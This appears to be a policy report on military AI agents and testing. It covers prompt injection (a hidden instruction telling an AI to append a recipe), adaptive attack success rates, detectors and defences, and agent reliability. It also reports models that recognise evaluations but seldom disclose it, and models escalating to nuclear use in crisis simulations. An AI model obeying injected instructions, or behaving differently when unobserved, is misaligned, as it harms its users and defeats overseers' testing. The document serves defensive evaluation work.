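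### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection differs from these errors because somebody causes it on purpose. Suppose an officer asks an assistant to summarise a 30-page report on field kitchens. On page 19, somebody has typed an instruction in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads the report to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The officer cannot see the instruction, but the assistant's software joins the officer's request and the report into one run of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to work on, so the assistant adds the recipe. The recipe is harmless, but an agent that can send messages or change a database could act on a harmful instruction.

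How often such attacks work depends mainly on whether the attacker can test and revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 38,675 pairs of web pages, most of them containing injections found on live websites over the previous year. Injections replayed unchanged succeeded between 0.5% and 4% of the time, depending on the agent. The researchers then had software run the agent, work out why each attempt failed and rewrite the injection until it worked or the attempts ran out. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against the weakest agent, with an average of 79%.

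*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes the same pattern. Fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, but a group of agents that exchanged notes while searching for better wording still succeeded. More capable models were better at working together this way, so progress in AI also helps attackers. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6%, but that average includes models from 2024, so it is a weak guide to any current product.

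Armed forces should plan for the higher figures, because an intelligence service can buy access to the same commercial model its target uses and practise attacks on it until one works. The service would not see the target's settings and tools, which should lower its success by an unknown amount.

### Safeguards for agents

One defence is a detector that checks each page before the agent reads it. Chen and colleagues paired every page containing an injection with a clean copy, which makes it possible to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. The table covers pages in their original web code, and the catch rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

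| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained on the pairs | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Mistral NeMo | 53% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

If an assistant reads 10,000 pages a day and ten contain injections, GPT-6 Astra would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 1,430 clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard would flag about 135 clean pages, which one person could check. Nobody had rewritten the tested injections to evade the detector, so an attacker who practised against it would probably get more through. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task, so a buyer has to test models in both situations.

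Because detectors miss some attacks, Braga and colleagues also want to limit what a successful injection can do. One way is to separate data from commands. One model receives only the officer's request and writes the list of steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and can return only the requested values, such as a date or a place name. Ordinary software then carries out the steps. The hidden line on page 19 could corrupt a value but not add a step. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2025 that completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Separation does not protect against false information, so if a planted report lists a destroyed bridge as open, the convoy will still set off for it.

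Authentication attaches proof of the sender to every instruction an agent receives, so that ordinary software can reject instructions from outside the chain of command. Agents that work together also need to authenticate one another. Braga and colleagues cite tests of unprotected groups of agents in which attacks, such as one agent posing as another, succeeded up to 100% of the time. Authentication does not prevent a trusted officer from forwarding a report without noticing a hidden instruction in it.

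Permissions limit the damage from whatever gets past these checks. In the Brazilian design, an administrative agent may collect logistics and financial data freely but can only write reports. An operational agent may propose plans to a commander. A tactical agent may raise alerts from live sensor data, but a human directly controls any action that affects a weapon.

A person must also approve steps with serious consequences, such as sending an order. The approval screen should show the exact action the software will take, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may describe a harmful step as routine. Requests should be few, since people who approve hundreds a day soon stop reading them.

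The Brazilian design is still only a proposal, but its suggested measures would suit a contract. They include how often injections succeed, the share of recommendations with a complete trail of evidence, how often people override the agent, and how long approval takes.

### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

Agents can also fail without any attacker. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To succeed 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

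Checking can close that gap. Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 90% of the errors and has the agent redo those steps. About one step in 1,000 then ends in an error instead of one in 100. The 50-step task would succeed about 95% of the time, and a 500-step task about 60% of the time.

Checking helps much less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. If a model reviews its own work and catches only 30% of the errors, the 50-step task succeeds about 70% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when the source is wrong, because the agent will copy the same wrong map reference every time. A better checker uses something other than the model, such as a program that recalculates fuel consumption or a second report from a different source. The check also has to run before any irreversible step.

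Assuming a constant error rate may be too optimistic. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents lost track of earlier information and built on their own mistakes as tasks grew longer. A supplier's results on 10-step tasks are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform on 50-step tasks.

### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas where companies build software alongside the battle managers who will use it. In the first event, in April 2025, crews worked through one scenario with their existing tools and a similar one with AI prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov.

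In the second, that July, crews matched weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human crew took 16 minutes to produce three, a Space Force general told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Henley (2025) reports a much larger advantage, 30 times as many options, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, so the two figures must rest on different counts.

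Not all the plans would have worked. In the general's example, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The Department of War rated the software as accurate as people, and reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, more than 1,800 of each company's solutions would be invalid. Checking just ten plans at two minutes each would take an officer 20 minutes, longer than the human crew needed to write its three. Software that automatically rejects impossible plans, such as infrared weapons under cloud, may save more time than faster planning.

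The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most impressive results. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI tools generated complete courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable.

That comparison sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the test was also hard for the people. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under time pressure, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had tidied every spreadsheet and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use.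 All the data was unclassified, and none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Organisers added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, so the sprint was a weak test of the fault that had appeared in July.

The organisers saw no invented facts from the tools, which worked from about 20 pages of prepared material. This supports giving a model a short, checked set of documents. One lieutenant described some of the plans as about "80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

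In May 2026 a larger event linked three tools from different companies, which identified objects, matched them with available forces and generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Accuracy matters more when tools are chained, because three tools that are each right 90% of the time will all be right together only 73% of the time. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the latest sprint, whose scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. A sponsor should ask for every tool's share of valid plans and for total times that include checking.

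### What simulated crises can show

An expert can check whether a weapon suits a target, but advice on whether to escalate a crisis has no agreed right answer, so researchers study it with simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let language models, now long out of date, lead eight fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and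 they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through an accident.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

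GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of turns would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. Much of the rest probably comes from the study's design, since Payne's models faced an opponent who retaliated and, in some games, a deadline for avoiding defeat. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other features.

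For anyone buying a decision aid, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is more worrying than the average. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others, which an officer who asked only once would not see. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about the threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate by eight percentage points. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

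*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on real events by having them assess the Iran conflict as it unfolded. The models tended to rate nuclear threats as plausible and a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely, but some overestimated the chance that Iran would formally abandon its non-proliferation commitments. This result does not undermine Payne's, because predicting what a government will do is a different task from advising it.

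A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the country or the wording, and compare a new model with the one it replaces. It can't show how often real officers would receive escalatory advice or act on it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and the options they offered left out common moves such as asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. A finished product, with its own documents and instructions, may also behave differently from the model alone. A force should therefore test the exact product it plans to use, run each question several times, and show staff how much the answers vary.

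### What companies will fix and what they won't

AI companies have commercial reasons to fix most of these faults, and newer models already resist prompt injections better. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 70% of email tests and 89% of tests on the messaging service Slack. Attacks on the newer GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 37% of email tests and 0% of Slack tests, though the samples were probably small. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. A defence sponsor will usually do better to buy and test new models than to fund its own research into invented facts, agreement with the user and general planning ability.

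Classified work is harder to leave to companies because they can't easily test a model on secret documents, and military abbreviations may confuse the model. The Air Force used unclassified approximations in its sprints partly because approving new software for classified networks can take months. Defence money could pay for test questions drawn from real classified documents, and for a way to run them on each new model inside the secure network.

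Hostile documents are a bigger problem for armed forces than for most companies, because an intelligence office reads captured files and enemy broadcasts every day, and the enemy may have written some of them to mislead the office's software. Many will be in foreign languages. In almost a quarter of the pairs that Chen and colleagues collected, the injection was in a different language from the page. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages, which would leave an intelligence office with large gaps. Military researchers could build their own pairs of clean and altered documents, such as intercepted messages and translated orders, and use them to train a detector.

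Poor communication links can cut a headquarters off from the data centres that run the largest models. Braga and colleagues suggest open models from the Llama or Mistral families, which a country can run on its own computers. However, small, older versions of these models did badly as detectors in tests by Chen and colleagues. BrowseSafe-Guard is even smaller, at 0.8 billion parameters, but did best, so training a model for one narrow job can make up for its small size.

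An agent that loses its connection halfway through a task needs a reliable record of what it has finished, or it may send an order twice or not at all. The Air Force could test this in its next sprint by cutting the network partway through a scenario and counting the duplicated and missing orders.

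## Testing systems before and after they are fielded

Armed forces call their checks on a new system test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking that it does the job its users need. For example, a launcher detector can pass verification but fail validation if its users need it to work in snow and the specification does not mention snow.

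### Eight steps

A full test programme for a launcher detector on a small drone would run like this:

1. Define the conditions of use. Planners write down the sensor, height, terrain and weather, how rare launchers are, who will act on an alert, and which error rates the commander will accept.
2. Build a test set that the developer has not seen, with pictures from those conditions.
3. Test the model alone on that set, and count misses and false alarms.
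4. Test it with operators in realistic conditions, including time pressure and broken links.
5. Attack it. A red team tries netting, decoys and jamming, as in DARPA's SABER exercises.
6. Field it with limits, for example in one region, in daylight, with a second source for every alert.
7. Monitor it by checking a sample of its outputs.
8. Retest it after each update, whether the update changes the model, the camera or the software around them.

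A 2024 AI manual from the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office requires government test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data", as Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. New pictures from the flights that supplied the training data would not be independent in any useful sense, because they share the same light, background and vehicles. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, adds that the services label their data by different conventions, so a service that wants to check another's model may first have to reformat its own test pictures.

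Testing the model alone can't reveal faults that arise between the model and the people who use it. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the RAF's inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. A test of any single component would have missed some of these causes.

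US investigators considered American forces likely responsible for a recent strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes outdated target databases and a missed note that one target was a school. A perfect image detector would not have corrected the outdated record. Testers could look for this fault by planting an outdated entry in an exercise and checking whether anyone catches it before the simulated strike.

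Luke Cropsey, then the general in charge of the US Air Force's battle-network programmes, argued for limits on AI use in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because in a narrow use operators still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can question a strange one. This check works for matching weapons to targets, but less well where the software is valuable only because it detects things people can't see.

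When retesting an updated system, testers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and read the ones where the answers differ, because two versions with the same average score can make different errors. If each version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, for example, the new one may have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 30 others, which operators who have learned the old version's weaknesses will not expect.

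### How many trials are enough

If a system fails 1% of the time, its chance of passing 299 independent trials in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 successes in a row can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester needs 2,995 successes in a row. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

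A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473. Many good systems also fail the 299-trial test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing it without a failure. To avoid rejecting such a system, a buyer has to pay for more trials and allow a few failures.

Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a supplier submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Testers can guard against this by counting earlier attempts and keeping some test cases back.

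This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A drone that films one launcher for ten seconds may produce 299 frames, but together they are much closer to one trial. Testing each combination of conditions separately also increases the number of trials. Two sensors, two viewing angles and three kinds of weather make 12 combinations, and 299 trials of each makes 3,588.

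Testers need to assess the false-alarm rate separately because launchers are rare. If one object in 1,000 is a launcher, and a detector finds 99% of launchers but wrongly flags 1% of other objects, only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

A test set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects would hide the high share of false alerts in the field, since 99% of the alerts in that test would be right. To make half the alerts right in the field, the developer has to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 3,000 ordinary objects with no false alarm. Pictures of ordinary lorries are easy to collect, but it is harder to find the 299 independent views of a rare launcher needed to measure misses.

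There is no agreement on how much evidence a commander should want. Programme offices increasingly present their evidence in an "assurance case", a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular range of uses. But Courtney found that each US service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios. If the Air Force approved software that monitors aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case. A joint rule on what counts as a valid trial would save money without forcing every service to accept the same level of risk.

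The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Air Force. They suggest comparing an AI system with how well its users did the job before they had it, because users will judge it that way. A detector that misses 10% of launchers is an improvement if tired analysts miss 20%, so a test should give both the same pictures.

### Confident and wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time.

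Military Times' retelling of the case makes clear that the 90% in the title was the program's own confidence, not a score from an earlier test. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said. Distribution shift is most dangerous in cases like this, because operators could not tell from the confidence scores that the program was handling unfamiliar data. Testing it on 300 pictures from the second sensor would have exposed the fault immediately, while even 10,000 from the first would not have helped.

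The case is five years old and concerns one experiment, so it illustrates the fault without showing how common it is now. More recently, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven system's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Developers have updated the detectors since then, so these figures don't describe the current product. They do support testing separately in different weather, because a single average across a mild year would have concealed the drop in snow.

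### Predicting accuracy before an operation

Commanders want to know how an AI system will perform in their next operation, but test results only show how it performed under test conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kuntz argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to make that prediction. Errors can come from the training data, the algorithm, or the way a user interprets the result. Some programmes measure these errors well, but Kuntz found no sign of measures that apply across the department. For example, the department's ethical principles require AI to be "reliable" without giving commanders a figure they can use.

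The gap matters most for what Kuntz calls a sensor and firing network, which would find hundreds or thousands of targets across a theatre of war, assign a weapon to each and fire. Kuntz thinks the United States needs such a network to stop a fast invasion and might have to let it run autonomously at times. Without reliable predictions, leaders could not know whether it would work or comply with the law of war, so they could not responsibly authorise it.

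A simple version of the missing tool is a table of measured results for each condition. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in clear weather and 60% in haze, and intelligence staff expect 12 launchers in clear areas and eight in hazy ones. The detector should find about 16 of the 20 (12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.6). If some launchers are behind smoke and nobody has tested the detector in smoke, the table has a blank, and the commander knows to send a second sensor. The hard research problem is filling in blanks without a full test, such as by estimating accuracy in smoke from results in haze and fog.

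Kuntz proposes a competition in which selected combatant commanders and the Pentagon's AI office would each develop tools for a few years before the defence secretary chose the best. The commanders would also test new ways of fighting in extensively measured wargames. The competition would cost more at first, but paying for two approaches is reasonable because nobody yet knows which methods predict well.

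Kuntz relied on public evidence, and classified work may be further along. Congress has since ordered a department-wide assessment framework. A framework can require every programme to measure accuracy the same way. That would supply the data for predictions, but somebody would still have to build the forecasting tools.

### Thirty days from release to use

Hegseth's rule that new models should be in use within 30 days of public release leaves little time for testing. The Department of War makes meeting this deadline a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. But the old pace was also a problem. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), and by then better models were on sale to the public.

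Thirty days is enough for some tests. If an expert takes ten minutes to run and mark each question, 299 questions take about 50 hours and 3,000 take about 500. Three experts working full-time could finish the larger set in a month, but only if the questions and marking rules were ready on the day of release, so most of the spending has to come before then.

Trials with operators are harder to fit into a month. At two hours each, 299 trials would occupy four crews for the whole month and would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. With eight approved suppliers, another model may arrive before the crews finish. Courtney reports that approval to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months, and that the army needs a separate approval for field equipment.

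Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. The rule that test data must be independent of the contractor's is in a department manual, not a statute, so the monthly Barrier Removal Board can presumably waive it. Courtney criticises the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay, and would prefer a standing certification with several tiers, so that programme managers know in advance what evidence they need. An assistant for travel forms could then be certified in days, while a targeting aid would have to wait for operator trials.

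Defenders of the 30-day rule argue that the military learns faster from field use than from tests. Hegseth plans to measure success by "continuous field experimentation", and he described the trade-off in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Simple arithmetic partly supports the defenders' argument. If 100,000 people each use an assistant five times a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will occur about 50 times on the first day. A test of 3,000 cases has only a 26% chance of revealing it.

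People can learn from a fault only if somebody notices it. After a strike, it may take months to establish what was in the building, and if the detector missed a launcher, there may be no record to check. Hegseth also wants funding to follow measures of usage and mission impact. Usage shows how much staff like a tool, but a fluent summary with a false sentence adds as much to that measure as a correct one. Mission impact is a better measure but much harder to collect.

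A force can get much of the benefit with less of the risk by running the new model in "shadow mode", where it processes the same live reports as the old one but operators never see its output. Testers then compare both models' outputs with what the force later confirms. The trial could start the day a secure network receives the model. It tests the model under real conditions on a large number of reports, but it can't show how operators would react to the new model's advice, so exercises are still needed for that.

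### Models that recognise a test

A newer weakness in tests of frontier language models is that the model may suspect it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether an agent stays within its permissions when it could bypass them.

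Models don't always reveal that they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently in service.

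Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without exceeding its permissions. By the earlier arithmetic, that would normally put its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the agent suspected a test in 96% of the runs and behaves better when it does, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With the same confidence, 40 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

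A system may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so the 0.3% figure may still be right, but the clean runs can't settle which figure applies. Testers can get closer to an answer by varying how realistic the scenarios are and checking whether behaviour changes too. Military scenarios with invented countries and tidy briefings are probably easy to recognise as tests. Real tasks replayed from a headquarters' logs would be harder to tell from work, and monitoring in service is harder still. This problem doesn't affect a launcher detector, which can't recognise a test.

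### The people who check

The Pentagon's main independent check on weapons, AI or otherwise, is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. It oversees the services' tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He argued in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of its work was redundant, was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons.

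Estimates of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office range from a half to three-quarters, mostly because they start from different totals. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) counted a fall from 94 employees to 45, including service members. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts before the order and 30 after it, a cut of two-thirds. A letter from two Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), starts from 126 authorised civilian posts and puts the budget cut at almost 80%. By January 2026 the number of civilian posts had risen back to 45.

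| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in GAO's table | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

Some of the programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in a fast-track purchasing scheme. The reorganisation also closed the emerging technologies directorate, an obvious place for AI expertise, although new cyber and space units grew faster than the rest.

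Former officials disagree about how much harm the cut to the Pentagon's testing office will do. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety, since the services run the tests themselves. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, accepted that weapons might arrive sooner but feared losing an evaluator with no stake in the programme. GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults but no case of one reaching troops, though such a case would be harder to find with fewer people looking.

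Outsiders also have less information now, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). An ally or a research sponsor could previously use those reports to see which faults kept recurring.

For AI in particular, Congress has ordered a new body. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team from across the department, led by its AI chief, to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and ethical principles, with levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. The act sets these deadlines:

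- 1 June 2026 for setting up the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on each type of AI application
- 1 June 2027 for the framework
- 1 January 2028 for assessing every "major" AI system

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and is tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. GenAI.mil and Maven should easily qualify. A detector on a drone that 200 operators fly might not, even though its mistakes could kill people. The framework is due 17 months after the 30-day rule, so the department will be using many models before it has a common way to assess them. The seven months between the framework and the last deadline also look short.

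The department must brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone, so committees should know whether the team exists. The public may have a harder time finding out. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the AI office to publish as much about its work as it did under its old name.

The same office told GAO that its Responsible AI Division is tasked with building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. But as of February 2026, the unit overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

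The standard test methods ordered in Memorandum 11 were due on 3 October 2026 and had to go first to two White House officials for review. The White House requires publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so the methods may be in use without being public. In that case, a supplier or an ally would have to ask for them.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is in service, staff can watch for distribution shift by checking a random sample of its outputs. Suppose a detector that looks for launchers in pictures is normally wrong 5% of the time, and analysts check 100 outputs a week. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more errors, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate rises to 15%, they have about a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. The sample has to include pictures in which the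 detector found nothing, so that analysts can find the launchers it missed.

Sampling will not catch rare, serious faults, so a force also needs reports from the people who encounter them. Memorandum 11 defines "AI incident response" to cover both accidental faults and attacks, from preparation to recovery. However, its public text never uses the term again or makes anyone responsible for the work. A classified annex may do so, and the House committee's draft reporting programme would fill part of the gap.

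A useful failure report would record the model version, the input, the output, the conditions and what the operator did next. With the version number, investigators can warn every other unit that runs the same model. They also need to know how often people use the system, because 12 failures in 4,000 uses is a rate of 0.3%, while 12 in 40,000 is 0.03%.

Operators may keep quiet if a report could damage their careers. US aviation faced this problem in the 1970s, and since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A defence version could similarly protect an officer who reports nearly approving a strike on a false detection, the kind of event that test scores and usage figures would not reveal.

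## Turning legal and ethical principles into requirements

Testers can measure how often a detector mislabels an object, but whether an officer may fire based on that label depends on legal duties that long predate the software. Military statements of AI ethics mostly restate these duties in general terms, so a research programme still has to turn them into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check.

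### What the law already requires

Most of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. If they doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it isn't.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
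- Precautions: planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.
- Legal weapons review: under Article 36, a state must check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare.
- Command responsibility: commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them.

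AI can help with some of this work, such as estimating how many people are in a building. It can't calculate whether their deaths would be excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. A commander has to make that judgement and defend it.

The duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, and better tools make more checks feasible. If a force can compare every target with last month's satellite picture in a few seconds, a commander will find it harder to justify skipping the comparison.

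Legally, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. Software can therefore contribute to a terrible error for which nobody is criminally liable. For example, an officer might reasonably trust a label that was wrong because an analyst with 500 other records to check had not updated it, while the developer had met the specification. A programme has to assign responsibility for data and software before anything goes wrong.

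In a weapons review, lawyers assess a particular version of a system, but the supplier may replace its model a month later. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. It would help if researchers built a fixed set of legally difficult cases, such as a clinic inside a barracks, that testers could rerun after every update.

### The US, NATO and British principles

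The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, NATO agreed six in 2021, and Britain published five in 2022. The three sets overlap a great deal.

| Aim | United States | NATO | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law | Assumed throughout | Lawfulness | Assumed throughout |
| People answer for what happens | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
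| Staff can understand and trace how a system works | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| The system works in its defined uses | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| People can detect faults and switch it off | Governable | Governability | No separate principle |
| Avoid unfair bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Consider effects on everyone concerned | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

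Britain's current rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It makes the principles binding on defence staff and tells each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams must also assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. An auditor can easily check whether an organisation has appointed an officer, but it is much harder to check whether that officer has ever stopped a project.

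None of the three lists sets a numerical threshold, so a programme could call a targeting aid "governable" because it has an off switch, even if operators never have time to decide whether to switch it off.

### Making human judgement testable

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define this phrase more precisely in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an action, and fall back on manual control. It would also require them to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

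A contractor could deliver all of these features in a form that nobody can use under pressure, so a requirement should also describe what operators must be able to do with them. The table gives examples of such requirements for software that recommends buildings for attack. The thresholds in it are invented.

| Question | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the operator see? | The source and date of each fact, the measured accuracy behind each score, and known civilian sites nearby | Ask operators how old the key evidence is. At least 95% answer correctly |
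| How long do they have? | At least 30 minutes for a planned strike on a building. New recommendations wait if the queue is full | Send recommendations at twice the expected rate and measure actual review times |
| How can they refuse? | Refusing takes no more steps than approving. Only a named senior officer can reverse a refusal | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many operators refuse |
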